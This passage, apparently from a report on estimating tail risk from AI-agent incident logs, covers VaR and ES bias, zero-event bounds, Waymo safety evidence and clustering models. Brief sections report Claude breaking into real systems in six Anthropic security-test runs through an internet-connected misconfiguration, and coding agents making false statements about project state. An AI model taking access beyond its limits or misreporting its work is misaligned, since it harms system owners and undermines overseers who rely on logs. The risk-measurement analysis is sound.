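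The underestimate does not depend on the invented numbers. *Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures* (Kim and Hardy, 2007) gives a simple case in which losses are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The true 95% ES is 0.975. With 100 observations, the estimate is the average of the five largest losses, which has an expected value of 0.970. The gap is tiny because these losses have no long tail, but the estimate is still too low on average, as in the 52-week example.

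Kim and Hardy then use an earlier bound on averages of this type to show that the ES estimate is always too low on average. Their result requires every observation to come from the same distribution, but the observations need not be independent, so it also covers incidents that arrive in bursts. Kim (2010), in *Bias correction for estimated distortion risk measure using the bootstrap*, extends the finding to a wider family of risk measures. A cleverer formula would not remove the problem entirely. Ko, Russo and Shyamalkumar (2009), in *A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE*, prove that no estimator of ES is unbiased unless it assumes something about the shape of the loss distribution. (CTE stands for conditional tail expectation, an actuarial name for ES.)

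### Setting the estimate aside as a reserve

A firm may care less about the average estimate than about how often losses exceed its reserve. *Unbiased Estimation of Risk* (Pitera and Schmidt, 2016) introduced the definition of "unbiased" given earlier, which treats the estimate as a reserve. For VaR at the 99% level, losses should exceed that reserve in 1% of weeks.

The VaR estimate in the 52-week example passes this test easily, even though it is 35% too low on average. Losses exceed the reserve only when a severe week follows a quiet window, which happens in 35% × 2% = 0.7% of weeks, below the permitted 1%. But after a quiet window, the reserve runs out in 2% of weeks, twice the permitted rate.

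The ES estimate fails the test. If the firm sets aside the estimated amount every week, the losses left over have an ES of about $345,000. With an unbiased estimate, that ES would be zero.

### When historical estimates are too high

An estimate can be far too high just after a bad year. In the example, 28% of windows contain two or more severe weeks, and the ES estimate is then 25% too high. The expected-loss estimate can be further off, at more than twice the true value after three severe weeks. An estimate can also stay too high after the risk has fallen. Suppose the firm has one severe week and completely removes the cause. Its ES estimate stays at $772,000 for a year, then drops to $10,000 when the severe week leaves the window, even though the agents did not change that day.

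A small difference in the true probability can determine whether the VaR estimate is too low or too high. If the chance of a severe week were 0.9% instead of 2%, the true 99% VaR would be $10,000, because 99.1% of weeks would be ordinary. But 37.5% of windows would contain a severe week and give an estimate of $1 million. The average estimate would be about $381,000, or 38 times the true value.

Overestimates of VaR also occur with smoother losses. In simulations by Danielsson and Zhou, 99% VaR estimates from 300 days of heavy-tailed data were 6% to 11% too high on average. Kim and Hardy show that whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the distribution, the level and the rule for picking a loss from the sorted list. They also show that for some extremely heavy-tailed losses, even a rule that usually underestimates VaR overestimates it. ES estimates are never too high on average,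 though an estimate from a single window can be.

### How much data VaR and ES need

A year of weekly records is a very small sample by the standards of finance. Insurers have no comparable claims history for AI agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* compares their position to that of early cyber insurers, who worked with sparse and inconsistent loss data.

Danielsson and Zhou split US share returns from 1926 to 2014 into separate samples of 300, 1,000 or 5,000 days, then resampled blocks of days within each one to see how much the estimate varied. They had 77,669 of the 300-day samples. With 1,000 days, the 99% confidence interval for the 99% value at risk (VaR) ran from 0.74 to 1.35 times the estimate. Even with 5,000 days, or 20 years of trading, it ran from 0.84 to 1.20 times the estimate.

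They also simulated 20 million samples for each of many settings to compare estimates with a known true value. The table shows the range that contained 99% of the estimates, as multiples of the true value, for losses with a tail about as heavy as that of the riskier shares.

| Length of sample | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 0.61 to 2.46 | 0.42 to 3.42 |
| 4 years | 0.74 to 1.51 | 0.59 to 2.27 |
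| 50 years | 0.91 to 1.11 | 0.84 to 1.31 |

The ES estimate is less precise than the VaR estimate at every sample length. In the share data, this also holds for the two longer samples, but at 300 days the ES interval was slightly narrower than the VaR interval. This is probably because resampling cannot produce a loss larger than the largest in the sample. At 300 days, the 99% ES averages only three losses, so it depends heavily on the largest.

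Danielsson and Zhou derive a formula for the difference. Let *a* be the tail index, a number that is lower when very large losses are more common. In large samples, and for *a* above 2, the variance of the ES estimate relative to its true value is

$$\frac{2(a-1)}{a-2}$$

times that of the VaR estimate at the same level. The average tail index of the shares was 3.31, which makes the ratio about 3.5. Comparing 97.5% ES with 99% VaR, the pair that bank regulators treat as roughly equivalent, lowers it to about 1.4. VaR would lose its advantage only with a tail index above 6, and none of the shares had one that high.

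The authors conclude that most users might as well estimate VaR and multiply it by a constant to get ES. That advice suits share prices, where losses of different sizes follow one smooth curve, but not the 52-week example. There, the typical error (the root mean square) is 59% of the true value for VaR and 60% for ES, because both estimates depend mainly on whether the window contains a severe week. Part of VaR's greater precision also comes from leaving out the size of the worst losses, which is hard to estimate but is what an insurer of AI agents most needs to know.

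In samples this small, the VaR estimate depends even on the rule used to read it off the losses. Pitera and Schmidt use the default rule in the statistics program R, which interpolates between neighbouring losses. With one severe week in 52, this rule gives a 99% VaR of $495,000 instead of $1 million. The average over all windows falls from $654,000 to $466,000.

The precision of the estimate depends largely on the number of observations in the tail. A sample of 1,000 days has about ten losses beyond the 99% VaR. Danielsson and Zhou calculate that, with a sample of that size, losses would exceed an estimate at the low end of the plausible range 1.62% of the time instead of 1%. An AI log divided into weeks would need about 19 years to reach 1,000 observations, and a 52-week window has roughly a sixth as many observations as their smallest sample. Dividing the same year into days would add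 rows without adding any severe incidents.

A partial remedy is to estimate a less extreme quantity and scale it up. Danielsson and Zhou multiply the 90% ES by 1.5 to estimate the 99% VaR. For a tail index of 4 and 300 days of data, this narrowed the range of estimates from 0.69–1.85 to 0.76–1.35 times the true value and removed the average error. With a heavier tail, the estimate was 7% too low on average. The method works when moderate losses help predict extreme ones. In the 52-week example they don't, so a quiet window gives an estimate of 1.5 × $10,000, or $15,000. An actual log of agent failures may fall between these two cases, depending on whether wrong edits and deleted databases have the same causes.

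### When the risk rises during the window

The risk in the example never changes, which makes the analyst's job easier than it would be in practice. If the chance of a severe week doubled to 4% just after a quiet window, the estimate would stay at $10,000 until a severe week happened. That would take 25 weeks on average, with about a 66% chance of no severe week in the first ten.

To measure this delay for exchange rates, Pritsker fitted a standard model to the daily rates of ten currencies against the dollar from 1973 to 1997. In this model, a large price move in either direction raises volatility the next day. If volatility starts at its average and the VaR estimate starts out correct, true VaR should rise on about 32% of days. Historical simulation raises its 99% VaR estimate only after a loss larger than the current estimate, which happens on 1% of days, so it misses a rise in risk on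 about 31% of days.

Most of these missed increases are small, around 7% on average, but they can accumulate. Pritsker simulated 200 years of daily data for each currency except the Italian lira, whose fitted model was unstable. The typical error was about 25% of true VaR. For the British pound, the estimate was more than 25% too low about a tenth of the time. During one two-year stretch, true VaR was 40% to 100% above the estimate for roughly ten weeks.

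Such spells hardly affect the long-run record. Losses exceeded the 99% VaR on 1.5% of days, not far from the intended 1%, and estimates for the pound were too high slightly more often than too low. With historical simulation, the correlation between errors 50 trading days apart was still about 0.5, so the estimate was likely to be wrong in the same direction for months. This is worse for a single firm than errors that change sign from week to week.

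Historical simulation also misses danger that does not cause a loss, because it uses only the portfolio's own losses. Investors who had bet on falling prices made a huge profit on the day of the October 1987 crash, so their estimated risk did not rise, although the market had plainly become more dangerous. When prices partly recovered over the next two days, these investors lost more than their estimated VaR on both days. For an AI firm, the nearest equivalent is a near miss. If an agent tries to delete a database and a backup saves the data, that week's loss may be close to zero and the estimate does not change, even though the firm has just learned that its agent can fail in this way.

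### What corrections can recover

Pitera and Schmidt tested how much of the shortfall a correction can remove. They split 4,000 daily returns of the NASDAQ-100 share index from 1999 to 2014 into 80 blocks of 50 days. From each block they estimated the 95% VaR, then counted how often losses in the next block exceeded it. Losses would exceed a correct estimate on 5% of days. They exceeded the historical simulation estimate on 6.9% of days, or 272 out of 3,950.

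To isolate the effect of the small sample from clustering and heavy tails, they repeated the test on simulated returns that were independent and normally distributed. In 10,000 repetitions, losses exceeded the historical estimate 6.7% of the time. The small sample alone can therefore produce most of the excess seen in the NASDAQ data.

Their correction assumes that losses follow a normal distribution. The usual formula for the 95% VaR adds 1.64 standard deviations to the average loss. The corrected formula is

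$$\widehat{\mathrm{VaR}}_{0.95}=\bar{x}+s\,\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}\;t_{n-1,\,0.95},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average loss, $s$ the standard deviation in the sample, $n$ the number of observations and $t_{n-1,\,0.95}$ the 95% point of Student's t-distribution. This distribution has wider tails than the normal and allows for the fact that the analyst had to estimate the standard deviation. With 50 observations, the formula adds 1.69 standard deviations instead of 1.64. That small change lowered the share of days with losses above the estimate from 6.1% to 5.5% on the NASDAQ data, and from 5.7% to 5.0% in the simulations.

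On 25 portfolios of US shares from 2005 to 2015, the correction helped less. Losses exceeded the estimate 7.3% of the time with historical simulation, 7.1% with the usual normal formula and 6.7% with the corrected one. On days when losses exceeded the VaR estimate, they came to 37% more than the historical estimates of 90% ES implied, and 29% more than a corrected version implied. In simulated normal data, the correction reduced the same excess from 17% to 3%. The correction handles small-sample error well but leaves most of the error from changing volatility and heavy tails.

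Kim and Hardy study a correction that uses the *bootstrap* and does not assume a normal distribution. The analyst draws many new samples from the original one, with replacement, and computes the estimate for each. These estimates usually average less than the original, so the analyst treats the gap as a measure of the bias and adds it to the original estimate. For ES, they prove that this adjustment always goes in the right direction, though it can make individual estimates more variable.

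In the 52-week example, the bootstrap correction raises the average ES estimate from $569,000 to about $692,000, which closes roughly half of the gap to the true value of $802,000. But it overshoots when the window contains a severe week. With one severe week, the estimate rises from $772,000 to $989,000, and with two it rises to $1.19 million, which is more than any week can cost.

Neither correction changes the $10,000 estimate after a quiet window. The standard deviation of 52 identical losses is zero, so multiplying it by a larger number still gives zero. Every bootstrap sample consists of 52 weeks that cost $10,000 each, so the measured bias is also zero.

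## What to conclude when the window holds no severe incident

A quiet year is good evidence that the probability of a severe incident is not very high, but it does little to rule out a moderate probability. The firm in the 52-week example has a quiet year 35% of the time, and even a firm with a 5% chance of a severe incident each week has a quiet year 7% of the time.

### The rule of three

Suppose each of $n$ weeks has the same probability $p$ of being severe, independently of the others. The chance that none of them is severe is $(1-p)^n$. If we set that chance to 5% and solve for $p$, we get

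$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Any higher probability would produce a quiet window less than 5% of the time, so this value is the 95% upper bound. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this *rule of three* in a medical journal in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero in more than 30 patients.

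For 52 quiet weeks the exact bound is 5.6% a week, nearly three times the true 2% in the example. The firm would need 149 quiet weeks to lower the bound to 2%, and a firm whose true probability is 2% has only a 5% chance of going that long without a severe incident. In practice, a firm can show that its risk is below some limit only if its true risk is well below that limit. If severe weeks come in bursts, 52 weeks provide less information than the formula assumes.

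The bound limits how often severe weeks happen, but a quiet log has no data on what they cost. If the analyst learned from another source that a severe week costs $1 million, the bound would allow an expected weekly loss of up to $65,000. The true expected weekly loss is $29,800, and historical simulation estimates it at $10,000.

Adding up upper bounds for many clients also overstates their total risk. Suppose an insurer has 200 similar, unrelated clients, each with a quiet year. If it priced every client at 5.6% a week, it would expect 11 severe incidents every week from a group that had none in 10,400 client-weeks. Applying the rule to the whole group gives a bound of 0.03% per client per week. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this compounding pessimism among the rule's main shortcomings, along with the fact that its results are hard to compare with estimates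 from logs that contain events.

### Priors for a count of zero

Bayesian methods give a full range of probabilities instead of a single bound. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values of $p$ were plausible before anyone saw the log, and updates it with the data. A common choice is the beta distribution, whose two parameters $a$ and $b$ act like an earlier record of $a$ severe weeks and $b$ ordinary ones. After $n$ weeks with $k$ severe ones, the average of the updated distribution (the *posterior mean*) is

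$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

With $k=0$, the numerator contains only the prior. The table shows four analysts who look at the same 52 quiet weeks.

| Prior | $a$, $b$ | Posterior mean | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, a standard choice that favours values near 0 and 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Uniform, with every probability equally likely | 1, 1 | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| About one severe week in 50 | 1, 49 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
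| About one severe week in 1,000 | 1, 999 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The Jeffreys and uniform priors are both meant to represent having little or no information, yet the uniform prior gives an estimate about twice as high. The ratio stays close to two however many more quiet weeks follow. A single week with a severe incident would reduce it to 1.3, with estimates of 2.8% under the Jeffreys prior and 3.7% under the uniform prior.

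The choice of time unit also affects the answer. A uniform prior on the weekly probability gives about a 50% chance of at least one severe week in the next 52. Treating the whole year as one trial, with a uniform prior on the yearly probability, gives 33%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes from such conflicts that analysts should put what they know into the prior. It also warns that choosing a vague prior or an upper bound to be cautious can lead to bad results when that number is used in a later decision, and it recommends being "candid" over being "conservative". For the firm, this means using the posterior mean to set a price and keeping the upper limit for questions such as whether to give the agent wider permissions.

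### How little failure-free operation proves

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out how much trust a program can earn by running without failure. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate and describe prior belief with a gamma distribution, which does for continuous time what the beta does for separate trials. Its parameters act like a record of $a$ failures in $b$ hours. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

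$$R(t)=\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}.$$

An observer who starts from a special kind of "complete ignorance" has $a=1$ and $b=0$, so the chance of surviving another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure becomes $t_0/(t_0+t)$. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. US guidance for airliners sets a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. This observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving a program an even chance of surviving another billion.

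A strong prior shortens the wait, but then the confidence comes from the prior. With $a=1$, the median time to failure is $b+t_0$ hours. Someone who wants a median of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must already believe, before testing, that the median is 999,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini also examined possible sources for such a belief and found each one weak. For instance, if a development method has succeeded on all of ten earlier products, an observer who started with no opinion of the method should still put the chance of failure on the next product at about 8%. Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence only slightly.

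The paper makes two further points that apply closely to AI agents. First, rare faults can go unnoticed for a very long time. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Second, a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so failure-free time from before the repair counts for less afterwards. A firm that replaces its agent's model every quarter has at most 13 quiet weeks with the current one. If the earlier weeks do not count at all, the bound after those 13 weeks is 21% a week.

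Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can show that a system meets modest reliability goals. The imaginary firm with 52,000 tasks a year and no severe incident can claim a rate below about 6 per 100,000 tasks. Showing a rate below one in a million would take it 58 years without a severe incident. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on a very low failure rate, and they cite UK nuclear guidelines that don't allow claims of a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety software.

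Standards bodies have disagreed about how to use statistical evidence of software reliability. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical targets for software errors because no method gave results trustworthy enough for the level required. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level while acknowledging that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

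### The driving-mileage argument

The best-known AI example of this problem is self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rule of three gives $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 400 years and 8.8 billion miles. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that road tests alone could not establish safety before release.

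*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that such mileage estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposed a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. This criticism applies to the figure of 8.8 billion miles but not to the 275 million, which Kalra and Paddock calculated with the binomial distribution.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Another reply is that the figure of 275 million miles is calculated without using anything engineers know about a car before it drives. Including that knowledge through a full prior requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify that much detail. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts instead from a claim that an expert makes about a system without being certain of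 it.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed this approach for self-driving cars. The assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability is no higher than some design goal $\varepsilon$, plus a floor below which no real car could go. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and *conservative Bayesian inference* uses whichever one gives the least support to the claim. If the claim is that the failure probability is at most $p$, and no failures have happened, the worst prior puts weight $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest at $p$ or a hair above it. The number of failure-free miles needed for 95% confidence is then about

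$$n\approx\frac{\ln\!\big(19(1-\theta)/\theta\big)}{p-\varepsilon}.$$

Zhao and colleagues set $p$ at the death rate for human drivers and the design goal, $\varepsilon$, a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets the design goal needs 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical figure, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

The method makes cautious assumptions about everything except the analyst's starting belief, so if that belief is wrong, the result can be wrong too. Suppose the analyst in the 52-week example is 90% confident that the weekly chance of a severe incident is at most 0.1%, but the true chance is 2%. After any 52 quiet weeks, the formula would wrongly give 95% confidence that the chance is at most 1.5%.

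This method also requires many more miles after an accident. For one claimed limit that Zhao and colleagues tested, a single death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. They also show that the worst-case prior depends on the quantity being calculated. Using the prior that is worst for one quantity to calculate another gives a result that is too optimistic.

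Their results for updated systems matter most for AI, because developers change models often. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs 19 million. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor has no separate confidence that the new version meets the design goal.

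Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for the possibility that one failure makes the next more likely. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record failures without their type. For software that decides when a car should intervene, such a log counts a false alarm and a missed hazard the same way, though their consequences are very different. The paper finds that assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

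### The fatal-crash evidence in 2026

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They now add more than 4 million a week, so they passed Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles within days. But that threshold applies only to a record with no deaths. In August, a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's comparisons with human drivers count crashes regardless of fault.

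With one death, the requirement rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. There may have been other deaths, since Waymo's figures imply about three crashes through June that killed or seriously injured someone. If each of the three killed one person, the requirement would be about 840 million miles. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance. Waymo had none in three cities, and the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate in each. Rates are per million miles.

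| City | Miles driven (millions) | Human rate | 95% upper bound for Waymo | Chance of no such crash at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 2.8% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 15% |

The Los Angeles result is convincing, the Austin result is borderline, and the Atlanta result is compatible with Waymo's cars driving no better than people. For less severe crashes, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety provides independent support. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

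These figures all pool many software releases, and the comparison covers surface streets only. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets are weak evidence of how the cars handle roadworks at freeway speed.

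### Incidents that happened but nobody recorded

Every bound so far assumes that a severe incident would have reached the log. The 141,006 security-test runs at Anthropic show what happens when this assumption fails. Before the July 2026 review, when the log held no break-ins, an analyst who applied the rule of three to those runs would have put the rate below $3/141{,}006$, or 2.1 per 100,000 runs. Once staff looked, they found break-ins in six runs, or 4.3 per 100,000, twice the supposed upper limit. (Counted as three incidents instead of six runs, the rate is 2.1, right at the limit.)

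The analyst's arithmetic would have been correct. The rule covers bad luck in which runs happened to go wrong, and it has no allowance for failures that nobody noticed. If each incident has a probability $\pi$ of reaching the log, the bound becomes about

$$\frac{3}{\pi n}.$$

With a $\pi$ of 0.9, as in the earlier example of staged failures, the bound rises by only a ninth. If the log records one severe incident in ten, the bound is ten times as high. If nobody has searched for a type of incident, $\pi$ could be close to zero, in which case a quiet log gives no useful bound.

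Reporting delay is easier to allow for, because we can give recent weeks less weight. If we use the delays in the AI Incident Database table above and ignore reports that take longer than three quarters, 52 quiet weeks count as about 44. This raises the bound from 5.6% to 6.6%.

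## How clustering of incidents changes the estimate

In the 52-week example, a severe week did not make the next one more likely. If severe weeks come in bursts instead, the same long-run number of them leaves longer gaps between bursts, so more trailing windows are quiet. Each quiet window is also weaker evidence that the risk is low, because neighbouring weeks are no longer independent.

### Why incidents cluster

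Some incidents share a cause. In the six runs Anthropic found in its first review, Claude could reach real systems because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Such incidents tend to be similar. They can affect unrelated users at the same time, and they stop when someone fixes the fault.

One incident can also trigger the next. Yan and colleagues describe a coding agent that misreads a failing test, edits the wrong file, and is then misled by the output of that edit when it next diagnoses the problem. They cite experiments in which planting errors in a model's context made its later steps less accurate, except in the tested variants that reason before answering. In a log, triggered incidents form a chain within one task or system, with follow-ups most likely soon after the first failure.

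Risk can also switch between calm and dangerous periods. A firm might give its agents wider permissions during a software migration and withdraw them afterwards. Its log would show more incidents during the migration, but they could be of different kinds, and none need have caused another. An analyst with only weekly totals can't tell this kind of cluster from one caused by a shared fault or by incidents triggering one another.

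### The 52-week example in bursts

Suppose the firm's severe weeks come in bursts of four. Every week has a 0.5% chance of starting a burst, whatever happened before, and bursts can overlap. A week is ordinary only if no burst started in that week or in the three before it, so the long-run share of severe weeks is

$$1-0.995^4\approx 1.99\%,$$

almost the same as before. Ordinary weeks still cost $10,000 and severe weeks $1 million. A quiet window now requires 55 weeks without a new burst, because a burst that started in the three weeks before the window would run into it. The chance of that is $0.995^{55}$, or about 76%.

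| | Independent weeks | Bursts of four |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of severe weeks | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Windows with no severe week | 35% | 76% |
| Windows with one to three severe weeks | 63% | 2% |
| Windows with four or more severe weeks | 2% | 22% |
| True 97.5% ES | $802,000 | $796,000 |
| Average ES estimate | $569,000 | $247,000 |
| Average shortfall | 29% | 69% |

The shortfall more than doubles because the third and fourth weeks of a burst add nothing to the capped ES estimate. A window that contains a whole burst gives an estimate of $1 million, which is only 26% too high, and such windows are far too rare to offset the quiet ones, which give $10,000. The estimate of expected loss is still right on average. But the true value is about $30,000, and the estimate is now $10,000 in three windows out of four and at least $86,000 in most of the others.

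Just after a burst, the estimate is too high. All four severe weeks stay in the window for 48 weeks after the burst ends, so historical simulation gives a 4 in 52, or 7.7%, chance of a severe week. After one ordinary week, the true chance for the following week is 0.5%, about a fifteenth of the estimate. During a burst, the estimate is too low. After the first severe week in an otherwise quiet window, the estimated chance of another the next week is 1.9%, although another is certain.

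Clustering also makes the rule of three's upper bound too low after a quiet year. If bursts last four weeks and $q$ is the chance that one starts in a given week, a quiet year requires that no burst start in those 52 weeks or the three weeks before them. The highest $q$ that would still produce a quiet year 5% of the time satisfies $(1-q)^{55}=0.05$, so $q$ is about 5.3%. The corresponding share of severe weeks is $1-(1-q)^4$, or about 20%, compared with 5.6% for independent weeks. With eight-week bursts, the bound would be 33%. A quiet log contains no evidence about how long bursts last, so the analyst must get that number from another source.

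### How to describe clustering in numbers

If incidents arrive independently at a constant rate, their counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Counts whose variance exceeds their mean are *overdispersed*. In the burst example, the number of severe weeks in a year has a mean of 1.03 and a variance of 3.9.

The usual replacement for the Poisson is the *negative binomial* distribution. It has an extra parameter $\alpha$, which makes the variance $\mu+\alpha\mu^2$ for a mean of $\mu$. The chance of a count of zero is then

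$$(1+\alpha\mu)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

A negative binomial distribution with the same mean and variance as the burst example gives a 61% chance of a quiet year. This is much closer to the true 76% than the Poisson figure of 36%, but it is still too low because the negative binomial produces that variance through many isolated incidents and a few very large bursts, whereas every burst in the example lasts four weeks.

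The *extremal index*, $\theta$, measures clustering among extreme events alone. It is roughly one divided by the average number of severe weeks in a burst, so it is 1 for independent weeks and 0.25 in the example. If severe weeks are rare and make up a share $p$ of the total, the chance of none in $n$ weeks is about

$$(1-p)^{\theta n}.$$

A year of 52 weeks therefore counts as only 13 independent ones, and $0.98^{13}$ is 77%, close to the exact figure.

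A *regime-switching* model assumes that risk depends on a hidden state, such as calm or dangerous. Each state has its own incident rate and a fixed chance of ending each week. Suppose calm periods last 120 weeks on average, with a 0.5% chance that any given week is severe, and dangerous periods last ten weeks on average, with a 20% chance. The long-run share of severe weeks is again 2%, and 55% of years are quiet.

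When incidents provoke one another, the standard choice is a *Hawkes process*, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In its most common form, the rate at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_t=\mu+\sum_{T_i<t} m\,e^{-\delta(t-T_i)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant background rate and the $T_i$ are the times of earlier incidents. Each incident raises the rate by $m$, and this increase fades at speed $\delta$. The *branching ratio*, $r=m/\delta$, is the average number of further incidents that each one triggers directly. *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026) explains that it is also the share of all incidents that earlier ones triggered. When $r$ is below 1, the long-run rate is $\mu/(1-r)$ and the average cluster contains $1/(1-r)$ incidents. When $r$ is above 1, the expected rate grows without limit. The burst example corresponds to a branching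 ratio of 0.75, with a background rate of 0.5% a week and an average of four severe weeks per cluster.

An analyst doesn't need exact times to estimate the branching ratio. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) does it from counts in successive windows. If the windows are long compared with the clusters, the variance divided by the mean approaches $1/(1-r)^2$, which gives

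$$r\approx 1-\sqrt{\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{variance}}}.$$

Under this formula, all overdispersion comes from incidents that trigger others. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) points to an alternative, the Cox process, in which the rate itself varies at random. A Cox process can represent a common factor behind many incidents, but not contagion between connected systems.

### Do errors by AI agents cluster?

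Yan and colleagues tested whether an agent's earlier errors help predict its next one. Their first dataset, AgentLogs, records coding agents working on five software projects. In 163 sessions, the researchers marked invalid actions and false statements about the project. In one session, an agent tried to read a script from the wrong location. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although the code it had inspected contained that step.

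They fitted a Hawkes-type model and a model without memory to 85 of the sessions, then compared them on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. Both models accounted for the project, the type of AI model and the time since the session began. The second dataset, ODCV-Bench, covers 950 runs of tasks in which an agent's goal conflicts with its constraints. The agents made 9,017 scored decisions, 270 of which contained a failure, such as a call to a tool that did not exist. This dataset has no timestamps for each step, so the models predicted whether each decision would contain a failure.

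The table shows how much the incident history improved the prediction. The gains are in log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a model assigned to what happened.

| Prediction | Gain from history | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs, timing of errors | 10.0 | 3.0 to 17.6 | 1.9 to 19.3 |
| AgentLogs, timing and type | 15.3 | 6.1 to 25.2 | 4.6 to 27.7 |
| ODCV-Bench, per 1,000 decisions | 4.2 | 1.9 to 7.0 | 1.6 to 7.7 |

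A gain of 10.0 over 52 errors is modest, a factor of about 1.2 per error. It also comes from few cases, since only eight of the 78 test sessions had more than one error and only 23 errors followed an earlier one. In an earlier comparison on 26 sessions with 20 errors, the timing gain was 1.9, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.5. In one of the five projects, the model with memory did slightly worse than the one without.

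Yan and colleagues call both analyses exploratory. They had already tried other models and another split of the AgentLogs data before choosing the larger test set, and the AgentLogs labels are provisional. The intervals don't account for either problem. Yan and colleagues also warn that missing records, changes in activity and differences in task difficulty can produce clustering. For example, an agent may make errors throughout a hard task even if no error causes another.

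The tests also cover a very short timescale. In AgentLogs, the model's memory of an error fades over a few minutes and resets with each session. This is evidence that errors cluster within a task, but it does not show whether deleting a database this week makes another deletion more likely next week. In a firm's weekly log, a burst of errors that lasts an afternoon increases that week's loss without making the following week more dangerous.

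### Hawkes models of cyberattacks

Records of cyberattacks are much longer than those of AI incidents. Studies of them began with Poisson models and later turned to Hawkes processes and epidemic models, according to *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026). In *Contagion in Cybersecurity Attacks*, Baldwin, Gheyas and colleagues used daily firewall data on attacks against ten internet services from January 2003 to February 2011. Attacks on a service tended to bring more attacks on the same service, and attacks on remote logins and encrypted websites also signalled more attacks on other services. These results imply periods of intense activity and periods of very little. The researchers did not remove false alarms from the data, but they warn that managers who ignore contagion may underestimate their risk.

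Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet (2020), in *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance*, found similar dependence among data breaches in the United States. A model in which a breach's effect builds over time fitted the data better than the usual model, in which the effect is strongest immediately. With such a delay, a few days without another incident would not show that the added risk had passed.

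*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) examined how much of this clustering is contagion, using 2,528 attacks from 2021 in a public log called Hackmageddon. A standard Hawkes model gave a branching ratio of 0.61. The researchers then added the dates on which new software vulnerabilities became public and let each disclosure temporarily raise the attack rate. This lowered the branching ratio to 0.36 and the average cluster size from 2.6 attacks to 1.6.

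Much of the apparent contagion was therefore a shared response to outside events. In a simulation with a true branching ratio of 0.71, the model that ignored outside events gave an estimate of 1.04, which would imply runaway growth. A model of AI incidents that left out new jailbreaks or model updates could overestimate contagion in the same way.

### Many users of one model

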